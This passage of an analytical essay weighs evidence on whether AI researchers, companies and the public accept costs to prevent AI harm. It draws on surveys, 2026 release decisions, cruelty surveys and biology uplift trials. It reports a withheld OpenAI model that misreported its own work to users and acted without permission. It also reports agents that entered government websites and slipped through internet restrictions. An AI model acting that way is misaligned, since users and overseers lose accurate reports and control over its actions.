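Some customers do act on behalf of other people. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. Some users left ChatGPT in protest, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store. These users may have feared being surveilled themselves, which would support only (a). But hardly any of them had reason to fear being targeted by an American autonomous weapon, so any objection they had to such weapons supports (b).

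Switching from ChatGPT to Claude was an easy way to object, because Claude does much the same work and anyone can download it for free. Many people may also have tried it because it was in the news. If Claude had been noticeably worse or twice the price, the number who switched would have shown how much people were willing to give up for other people's safety.

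## What developers say and do

An AI company that holds back a finished model can lose customers to its rivals, while a user gives up almost nothing by switching chatbots. Developers' choices are therefore some of the best evidence on reading (c), that people will give up money, speed or convenience to prevent harm. AI researchers have also answered surveys about the risks, though many work at universities rather than at the companies that build the most powerful models.

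### What AI researchers think of the risks

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. People who care about AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

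Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both. These respondents may think the risks deserve attention, but less than they get.

Only 17% agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". This doesn't show that respondents would sacrifice progress for safety, because the statement combines two complaints. Someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth the delay would disagree with it, and so would someone who thinks it causes no delay.

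Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the average ratings differed by profession.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
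| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were the most likely to call the risks overstated but the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. Perhaps they see safety work as part of making a product work. The sample included at most 18 people from industry and about ten safety researchers, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence. The groups differed much more over whether the risks are overstated, as expected, since people who think a danger is exaggerated seldom choose to work on it.

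Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could also be reversed, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about supervising it. Field also had participants read one of four short passages, most of them warnings, and their opinions barely changed. Either way, these researchers disagree mostly about whether people will be able to control AI, and Shah hopes evidence can settle that kind of disagreement.

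In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with thousands of respondents. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, according to Field. Many presumably went on working on AI. They could do so without being reckless, because a researcher can reasonably think that AI will arrive whether or not she quits, or that its benefits justify the risk. Worry is therefore poor evidence for (c).

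An older survey comes closer to testing (b), that people don't want AI to harm anyone. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or a similar conference. Of these, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, and 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 6% for military logistics. Few of them had reason to fear that such weapons would target them, so their opposition is decent evidence of concern for other people.

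Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on these weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The question was hypothetical, and a machine learning researcher could easily find another job in 2019. Still, Zhang and colleagues point out that more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition in 2018 against Project Maven, a Defense Department project to analyse images with AI. The researchers also trusted the military less than the public did. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the US rated their trust in the US military to develop and use AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average, compared with 1.56 among American adults.

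### Researchers and the public compared

Researchers and the public seldom answer the same questions about AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions in May 2024. They asked only about AI that has experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain, which both groups thought unlikely to exist yet.

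| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Researchers who agreed | US adults who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
| Developers should never choose to build it | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |

The public was more cautious than researchers on all three. The two groups had similar expectations about when AI with experiences might arrive, so timing doesn't explain the gap. Fear explains some of it, since 59% of the public and 46% of researchers thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences. Researchers also have more to lose than most people, because a promise never to build something ends their work on it.

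Among researchers, 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, compared with 70% of the public. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether to regulate now. These answers are weak evidence about other subjects, and Dreksler and colleagues note that the question about safeguards didn't specify who might be harmed. Some respondents could have been thinking of harm to the AI.

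### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more often dishonest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

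Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model that stops to ask permission at every difficulty gets little done, while one that never gives up may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but also less trustworthy. This trade-off slightly weakens the commercial argument that safety is part of what customers pay for, because here OpenAI had to choose between two things customers want.

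This was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which made the announcement a day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often launched products and competes with Anthropic for attention. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements now slow its releases in general.

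It is hard to tell why OpenAI delayed the model, because concern for people, fear of punishment and fear of losing customers all favoured doing so. Customers would soon have noticed an assistant that lied about its work. The company also had reason to fear regulators and lawsuits, since it had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. On the other hand, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns after internal tests, before any outsider could have complained about the model.

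OpenAI's pauses in training are more informative, because some of the models involved weren't for sale and so had no customers to lose. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays". In September the company paused training again, this time on its most capable models, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A model in training can attack its developer's systems, or someone else's, in which case the developer may have to pay for the damage. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will spend money and accept delays to protect itself from misaligned AI. Reading (a), that people don't want AI to harm or control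 *them*, is enough to explain that.

OpenAI is also the main source on the competitive harm from the pauses, and it gains from looking careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, cite the September pause and its "real competitive cost" as a reason for shared standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks. It said no security incident had prompted this, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If so, the delay is better evidence of concern than a pause after an embarrassing failure, although a company that calls for a slowdown also has its reputation to protect.

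OpenAI was more willing to accept the risk of misuse. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks after the break-in, although it was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the release while it strengthened its safeguards. So it sold a model that could help hackers, with safeguards, but held back one that didn't reliably follow instructions. These are only two decisions, but they fit the general pattern that people agree more about misalignment than about misuse.

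### Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made a smaller sacrifice that mostly benefits strangers by limiting the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice tasks. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained without these precautions scored 90.5%.

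*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It probably lost little money, since it says the model kept its general coding skills, but companies that want to test their own defences get a somewhat weaker tool.

Moonshot had little commercial reason to do this, since a hacker's victims need not be Moonshot's customers. Regulation is a more plausible motive. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software. Moonshot could hardly have retrained its model in a week, but it may have expected the rules.

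Foreign governments had also criticised Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. In July, the US standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute published an evaluation that found the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to hack. Forkast (2026) reported that Moonshot still planned to publish the model's weights four days after the evaluation came out.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Kimi K3 arguably met this standard, because it was well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached between 28 and 29. But the standard loosens whenever another developer builds a model that is better at hacking than any before it. The standard also considers only ability, and a weaker model that anyone can download and alter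 may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses to help. So Moonshot's choice supports (b) a little, if concern for people was part of the reason, and it supports (c) only for a small sacrifice.

### Commitments, spending and lobbying

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Within a year the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. Leike says in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) that the team sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He gives no figures, so his account doesn't show how far short of the promise OpenAI fell. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that delaying releases for safety would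 be fine, and they did accept delays in 2026, after a much more public failure.

OpenAI also loosened some of its written rules. Its Preparedness Framework describes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what safeguards they require. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people on a large scale, according to TechRider's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. It chose to rely instead on rules for users and monitoring after release. This matters here because manipulation is a way of controlling people. One safety researcher found the change reasonable, since manipulation is hard to measure before anyone uses the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained that the company had quietly reduced its commitments, for instance by no longer requiring tests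 of models it had trained further for a special purpose.

TechRider also reports that the revision allowed OpenAI to release a model with critical risks if a rival had already released a similar one. Among other conditions, OpenAI said it would announce any such change publicly. The clause has some logic because holding back a dangerous model prevents less harm when people can get a similar one elsewhere. But if every company had such a clause, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them.

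Another part of the revision was a smaller change than it seems. OpenAI's old rules barred it from releasing any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. It now releases models with high or even critical abilities, but these ratings describe what a model could do without safeguards.

Companies rarely publish what share of their total spending goes to safety. The closest figure is OpenAI's August estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitored work made up half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add about 10% to the total, which is substantial and more than the 5% or so that Anthropic devotes to classifiers when it runs some of its models. But monitoring catches agents that might attack OpenAI itself, while classifiers mainly protect third parties from users.

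Lobbying shows what companies want when lawmakers propose to regulate them. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and let the state sue over violations that caused serious harm. In a letter to the bill's author, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

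Kwon may have been right that national rules are better than a patchwork of state ones. But in 2024 OpenAI was opposing a state rule that might soon have bound it, when there was no comparable federal law to take its place. Its later support for shared standards would be more convincing if it backed a specific law that placed a burden on the company.

### Why the motive matters

Suppose a precaution costs a company C. As before, H is what the company would lose in a scandal and t is the chance of one. Let D be the harm that the precaution prevents to other people, and w the weight that the company gives it. The company takes the precaution if

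C < t × H + w × D.

Suppose a precaution costs £2 million. A company expects it to save £1.5 million by avoiding a scandal, and values preventing the harm to others at £1 million. The company takes the precaution because the total benefit is £2.5 million. Without the threat of a scandal, the benefit falls to £1 million and the company doesn't take it. The company cares about people, but not enough to spend £2 million for their sake alone. So it can be a mistake to ask which motive was the real one, because a decision may need both.

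In 2018, for example, after the petition about Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and two of its executives wrote about global competition for leadership in AI. By then the protests were years in the past and governments were eager customers. Google's leaders may have sincerely changed their minds about defence, but anyone who relied on the pledge in 2018 was relying partly on pressure from the protesters.

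OpenAI separates its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments more openly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what laws such as the EU's AI Act require, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The voluntary practices could in principle continue if lawmakers repealed those laws, but OpenAI can rewrite them whenever it likes, as it did in 2025.

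Outside pressure can still be useful. A law that stays in force for decades may protect people better than a kind chief executive who might retire next year. The danger is that people will take good behaviour under pressure as proof that the pressure is unnecessary, and then remove it.

### Staff and their leaders

Staff at AI companies have often asked for more caution than their leaders wanted. Besides the Maven petition and Leike's resignation, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. But people who sign such letters are not a random sample of staff, and their colleagues may agree with the leaders. Employees who disagree most with their leaders may also leave, as Leike did, which would make the remaining staff look more contented.

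By 2026 the leaders sounded much more like the signatories. Amodei and Pachocki signed the employees' statement in July. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote that slowing down would be "well worth this cost" and that competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. When the researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, the company acted on them.

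Leaders still have more power than staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Leaders also answer to investors, so they may choose differently from their staff even if they want the same thing.

Reading (a) fits developers best, because OpenAI's biggest sacrifices in 2026 also protected OpenAI. Moonshot's filtering and researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons give some support to (b), but companies still release models that could help malicious users do a great deal of harm.

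Reading (c) seems true of some developers up to a point. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a finished model without waiting for its rivals, and Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. But they also want standards that stop cautious companies from falling behind, which suggests they doubt they could keep making such sacrifices alone for long. They have some reason for doubt if other companies are behaving as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

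## How many people would use AI for mass harm, and how much it helps them

When a developer restricts a model, it has to guess how many of its users are dangerous and how much the model would help them. In the formula for the risk from a malicious minority, these are p, the share of people who want mass harm, and q, the yearly chance that each of them succeeds. The examples so far used invented values for both. The best evidence on p comes from surveys of cruelty and the history of terrorism. The best evidence on q comes from trials in which beginners attempt biology tasks with and without AI. All of this evidence is indirect, because few people would admit to planning a massacre and researchers can't ethically help anyone carry one out.

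### Surveys of cruelty

Psychopathy is a mixture of callousness, manipulativeness and, often, impulsive antisocial behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of people have it. The estimate depends heavily on the test, and falls to 1.2% with a well-known clinical checklist that gives a lot of weight to crime. Studies mentioned in *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* put it as high as 21% in some groups. About 2% is a reasonable guess under a fairly strict definition.

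Even if we knew exactly how common psychopathy is, we would not know p, the share of people who would use AI for mass harm. Callous people may hurt others to get what they want, but killing thousands of strangers would rarely help them get it.

Questions about cruelty come closer to showing how many people might use AI for mass harm. The psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler developed a questionnaire that measures how readily people pursue their own interests at others' expense. More than two million people have taken a version of it on their website. About 3% score at least 4 out of 5. Someone who agrees with every cruel or selfish statement and disagrees with every kind one would score 4. The three also published answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries with *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (2024). Nearly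 17% of them agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two.

These samples are not representative, because people who look online for a test of their dark side may be unusual. Some were surely joking and others may have hidden their cruelty, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

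A bigger problem is that agreeing with a statement is very different from attacking someone. If 17% of America's roughly 260 million adults would like to make some people suffer, that is about 44 million people. Guns are easy to buy in the US, yet the FBI counted only 48 active-shooter incidents in 2023, in which someone tried to kill people in a populated place. That is about one incident for every 900,000 people who supposedly have the wish. Most of the 44 million presumably had one person in mind, such as an abusive parent, or were just venting.

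The shootings themselves may be a better guide to p. There is about one incident a year for every five million adults. But many of these attackers had a grievance against a particular school or workplace and might not have wanted to kill a million strangers. On the other hand, someone who did want to kill a million people might see no point in using a gun, and so wouldn't appear in these figures.

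### Punishing evil people forever

Someone can also want terrible things to happen to others because he thinks they deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay about people who are certain they are right, hate their opponents and will use any means against them, includes a survey on this. The researchers questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed quality checks, such as paying attention and not admitting to dishonest answers.

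They then looked for respondents who gave three answers. These people agreed that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". They chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In the US, the UK and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents gave all three answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

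Random clicking could explain part of these figures, but not all. Three of the seven answers to the question about hell counted as agreement, and "forever" was one of 11 options for the length of the punishment. A person who clicked at random would give both answers about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11), and almost any position on the slider would then meet the condition about 1% of humanity. People who always pick the most extreme option could account for more of the result. The researchers warn that online samples are unrepresentative, that translations may differ in meaning and that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable.

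One percent of humanity is more than 80 million people, so respondents who took the number seriously were thinking of many more people than Hitler and Stalin. But many people are bad at imagining small percentages, and a slider from 0% to 100% makes it hard to choose a tiny share.

The share of people who qualified fell to 7–11% in the US, the UK and Pakistan when the statement was that they themselves would create a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever. It would presumably fall much further if they actually had to build the system and hear the victims suffer.

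Most of these respondents are probably not part of the malicious minority. Someone who wants evil people to burn forever may well consider terrorists the most evil of all, and wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25). Their answers count more against reading (b) of the convergence claim, that people do not want AI to harm or control anyone. The danger is that a powerful person with such views might also decide who counts as evil.

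### What a button poll measures

Surveys can also make ordinary caution look like malice. In May 2026, YouGov asked about half of the 1,112 US adults in its *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) survey to imagine that everyone in the world privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Of those asked, 64% chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% weren't sure.

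The fifth of Americans who chose red may think that blue is a pointless gamble, since everyone would survive if everyone pressed red. Or they may not trust enough other people to press blue. Their choice doesn't show that they would let billions of people die to save themselves.

Red can even be the right choice for someone who cares about everybody equally. Suppose she thinks every possible split of 8 billion votes is equally likely. Pressing blue gives her a 1 in 8 billion chance of deciding the result and saving about 4 billion people, so on average it saves half a life. It also gives her a 50% chance of dying, an average loss of half a life, so she should be indifferent. If she thinks blue is likely to lose badly, she saves more lives on average by pressing red.

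YouGov asked the other half of the sample the same question with purple in place of red and yellow in place of blue. Purple got 24% and red got 19%, a difference that may be chance. But only 49% of Republicans pressed blue, while 63% pressed yellow, perhaps because blue is the Democrats' colour. Answers that depend on the colour of a button are probably weak evidence of whether someone would let half the world die.

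A pollster could test for malice by making both buttons safe for the person pressing them. People would then choose red only if they wanted others to die, misread the question or thought it was funny.

### Groups that wanted mass death

A few groups have tried to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo, the doomsday cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, had about 10,000 members in Japan, a great deal of money and several trained scientists. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and nobody fell ill. The nerve gas injured thousands of people and killed more than a dozen, far fewer than could have died on one of the world's busiest subways if the attack had gone as planned.

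Aum had more money and education than almost any lone attacker would have, but it lacked practical skill and could hardly ask outside experts why its experiments kept failing. It also rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid. AI might have helped with the failed experiments, since Aum could have asked a chatbot about its mistakes without raising suspicion, but it would have helped much less with the threat of a raid.

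Al-Qaeda also tried to make anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001 and never produced a weapon. It killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 with hijacked planes. People who want to kill often choose a method they expect to work, which is a reason to think some would switch to biological weapons if AI made them reliable.

No private group has killed more than 10,000 people in a single attack since 1945, which puts a rough limit on the risk before AI. If the yearly rate of such attacks had been 3.75%, the chance of seeing none in 80 years would have been e^(−80 × 0.0375), or about 5%, so the rate was probably lower. The risk in recent years could have been higher than this limit, because genetic engineering did not exist for the first part of the period and far more people understand it now than in 1980.

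Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The researchers attribute about 60% of the deaths to totalitarian regimes, such as those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and another 30% to authoritarian ones. Rebels and other groups outside government therefore account for at most about a tenth. The researchers say they aren't historians and many of their classifications are debatable, but no plausible change to them would make lone attackers the main killers in this period.

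Many of those who took part in mass harm thought they were making the world better. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before it brought him any power. A survey asking people whether they wanted to cause mass harm would probably have missed such people, because they would have said they wanted to prevent it.

### Malice among the powerful

If only a small number of powerful people can use the most dangerous AI, the relevant figure is the share of that group who are malicious. Some researchers who study dark personality traits argue that this share is higher than in the general population, because ruthless people want power more and are willing to lie and threaten to get it.

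There is some evidence for this. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from organisations, which included managers and executives. This was higher than the rate in samples of students or the wider community, and almost three times the overall rate of 4.5%. Maier, Dian and Oschatz (2022), in *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?*, gave candidates for German state parliaments a short questionnaire on the same trait that Moshagen and his colleagues measure. The candidates scored at least half a point higher than German students had, on a scale from 1 to 5.

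Half a point is a large difference on that scale, but politicians also differ from students in age and many other ways. The samples from organisations included advertising and procurement staff, who don't hold much power. Dark traits can also keep people out of power. Psychopathy is more common among prisoners and homeless people, and colleagues may eventually notice that someone is a narcissist.

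If powerful people were three times as likely as others to be malicious, allowing only 10,000 of them to use the AI would still exclude nearly all malicious users. In the earlier example, the chance that such a group included a malicious person would rise only from 1% to 3%. But a president who is merely callous can do more damage than a lone attacker who wants everyone dead, especially with AI that carries out orders soldiers would refuse. Any overrepresentation of malicious people among the powerful therefore matters more for coups and wars than for terrorism.

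### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best experiment on how much AI helps with biology. In a real laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn the kinds of skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught them anything except safety and how to use AI, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

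Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it) and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

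The models often gave wrong answers when a task required both analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold a pipette, which is hard to learn from text.

The trial therefore gives good evidence that mid-2025 AI didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. It gives weaker evidence about malicious users. A fanatic might keep trying for years, while a participant could give up after failing. About half the participants studied biology or a related subject, so a random angry person might do worse than they did. The models are also more than a year old, and AI has improved a lot since then.

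### Beginners at a computer

AI helped much more when the work didn't involve a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners used a computer to answer difficult biology questions and work on design problems, some taking up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests that experts also took, beginners with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

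The AI models often did better alone than the beginners did using them. The beginners apparently asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers, so the measured benefit would probably grow as they learned to use AI or trusted it more. Almost 90% of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But they were answering test questions, and a model might refuse more often if a user said he wanted to kill people.

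Both trials used models from 2025, so the difference between 1.4 and 4.16 probably has more to do with the tasks than with progress in AI. Zhang and colleagues also had a much smaller sample, with 57 participants. An attack requires both planning and laboratory work, and a better plan hardly helps someone who can't keep cells alive. Suppose that each has a 1 in 100 chance of going well, independently of the other. The chance that both do is 1 in 10,000. If AI makes good planning four times as likely and good laboratory work 1.4 times as likely, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,800. That is between five and six times the original chance, but the attacker would still almost certainly fail.

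There is less evidence on newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that AI helps much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But it also cites a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. Inaccurate guidance was one of the mid-2025 models' shortcomings. The finding doesn't show whether a beginner could now follow the guidance successfully. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with models from late 2026 would test that.

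### A trial with two open-weight models

A much smaller trial did use recent models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-release test of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The company recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier open-weight model. An expert scored the plans, and the participants did no laboratory work.

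Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help with biological weapons.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Everyone in the trial had AI, so the trial can't show how much AI helped. The risk from a malicious minority also depends on the few people who do unusually well, so the person who scored 56 matters, even though the company reasonably treats that score as an outlier that makes the averages hard to interpret. If one in ten untrained people could write a half-decent plan in an afternoon, a median score of zero would not be very reassuring. But with only ten people in each group, the person who scored 56 may simply have been exceptional.

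Tests of knowledge look more worrying. On a set of practical questions about working with human pathogens, all 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI compared scored between 48% and 61%. The typical human expert, answering questions in their own field, scored less than 31%. So a lack of expert knowledge is no longer much of an obstacle for anyone who can use such a model, though a lack of practical skill, equipment or patience still is.

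### When anyone can download the model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban a suspicious user or withdraw the model. It can no longer do either once people have downloaded the weights, and someone with moderate skill can retrain a copy to stop refusing requests.

Many open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests in the first place. Reflection AI gave the same 13 models about 400 biological requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused 65% of them, and only one model refused more. Ten of the 13 refused less than 36%. All 13 answered nearly all the harmless biology questions, so the models that refused a larger share of the dangerous requests weren't much less useful.

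Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, but anyone can rent that hardware, and many companies offer open-weight models online. The best of these models are months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions on a closed model may therefore only delay a malicious user until an open-weight model catches up. The delay is still useful if governments use the time to work on vaccines, air filters and better checks on DNA orders.

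Reflection AI defends its release of Beam by arguing that the model's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of comparable open-weight models, is small. This is much the same reasoning as OpenAI's clause about rivals' models, and it has the same weakness when every company relies on it. If ten companies each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, none of them adds much risk, but together they may add a great deal. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking, avoids some of this problem because the model people download never had the dangerous ability.

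Open weights also help defenders. Independent researchers can examine the model for flaws, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. These benefits are easier to observe than a small change in the chance of a catastrophe, but they aren't necessarily larger.

### What attackers have done so far

Records of attacks on software are much better than records of attempted biological attacks. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026 people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, roughly the same share as before.

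Because the total number of flaws has grown so much, the steady 1.4% implies about 1,400 exploited flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. Attackers therefore seem to have kept pace with the increase. The damage may not have doubled, though, because many of the new flaws could be in obscure programs, and defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it.

AI companies' misuse reports show more directly what malicious users want. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and had threatened to publish it unless they paid. That November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about thirty targets. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded.

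These users wanted money or secrets, and both goals require the victims to stay alive. Their success suggests that AI is already good at saving skilled or semi-skilled attackers time, but it is weak evidence of whether AI can give a would-be mass murderer skills he lacks. The reports also include only people the companies caught, so they miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

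### Which numbers we know

Some of the quantities in the argument are known to within a factor of ten, but the two most important ones aren't.

| Quantity | Evidence | Known within a factor of ten? |
|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | More than a billion | Yes |
| People who could get a capable model to ignore its safeguards | No count, and open-weight models keep raising the number | No |
| Share of people with psychopathy | 1.2% to 4.5%, depending on the test | Yes, but most of them don't want mass harm |
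| Share of people who want mass harm (p) | Surveys that measure something else, and a handful of terrorist groups | No |
| How much mid-2025 AI helped beginners in a laboratory | 0.74 to 2.62 times, according to Hong and colleagues | Yes |
| How much the best current AI would help them | No comparable trial | No |
| Yearly chance that a malicious person succeeds (q) | Very few attempts, nearly all of them failures | No |

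The uncertainties in p and q multiply. Suppose a billion people have access, p is between one in 100 million and one in a million, and q is between one in a million and one in a thousand. The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe then ranges from 0.001% to 63%. Two people could agree completely about what AI should be for, yet the one who accepts the low estimate would publish nearly every model and the one who accepts the high estimate would support very intrusive controls.

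If AI helps attackers only modestly, the historical record limits how high the risk could be. Before AI, the chance of a private attack killing more than 10,000 people was probably below 3.75% a year. At the top of the plausible range from the laboratory trial, AI would make each attempt 2.62 times as likely to succeed. If nothing else changed, the yearly risk would then be below about 10%. But if current models multiply an attacker's chances by a hundred, the record hardly limits the risk.

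Researchers could measure that multiplier much better within a year by repeating the laboratory trial with current models and with people who have some training. They have no similar way to measure p, because people who would use AI for mass harm are too rare to find in a survey and have strong reasons to lie.
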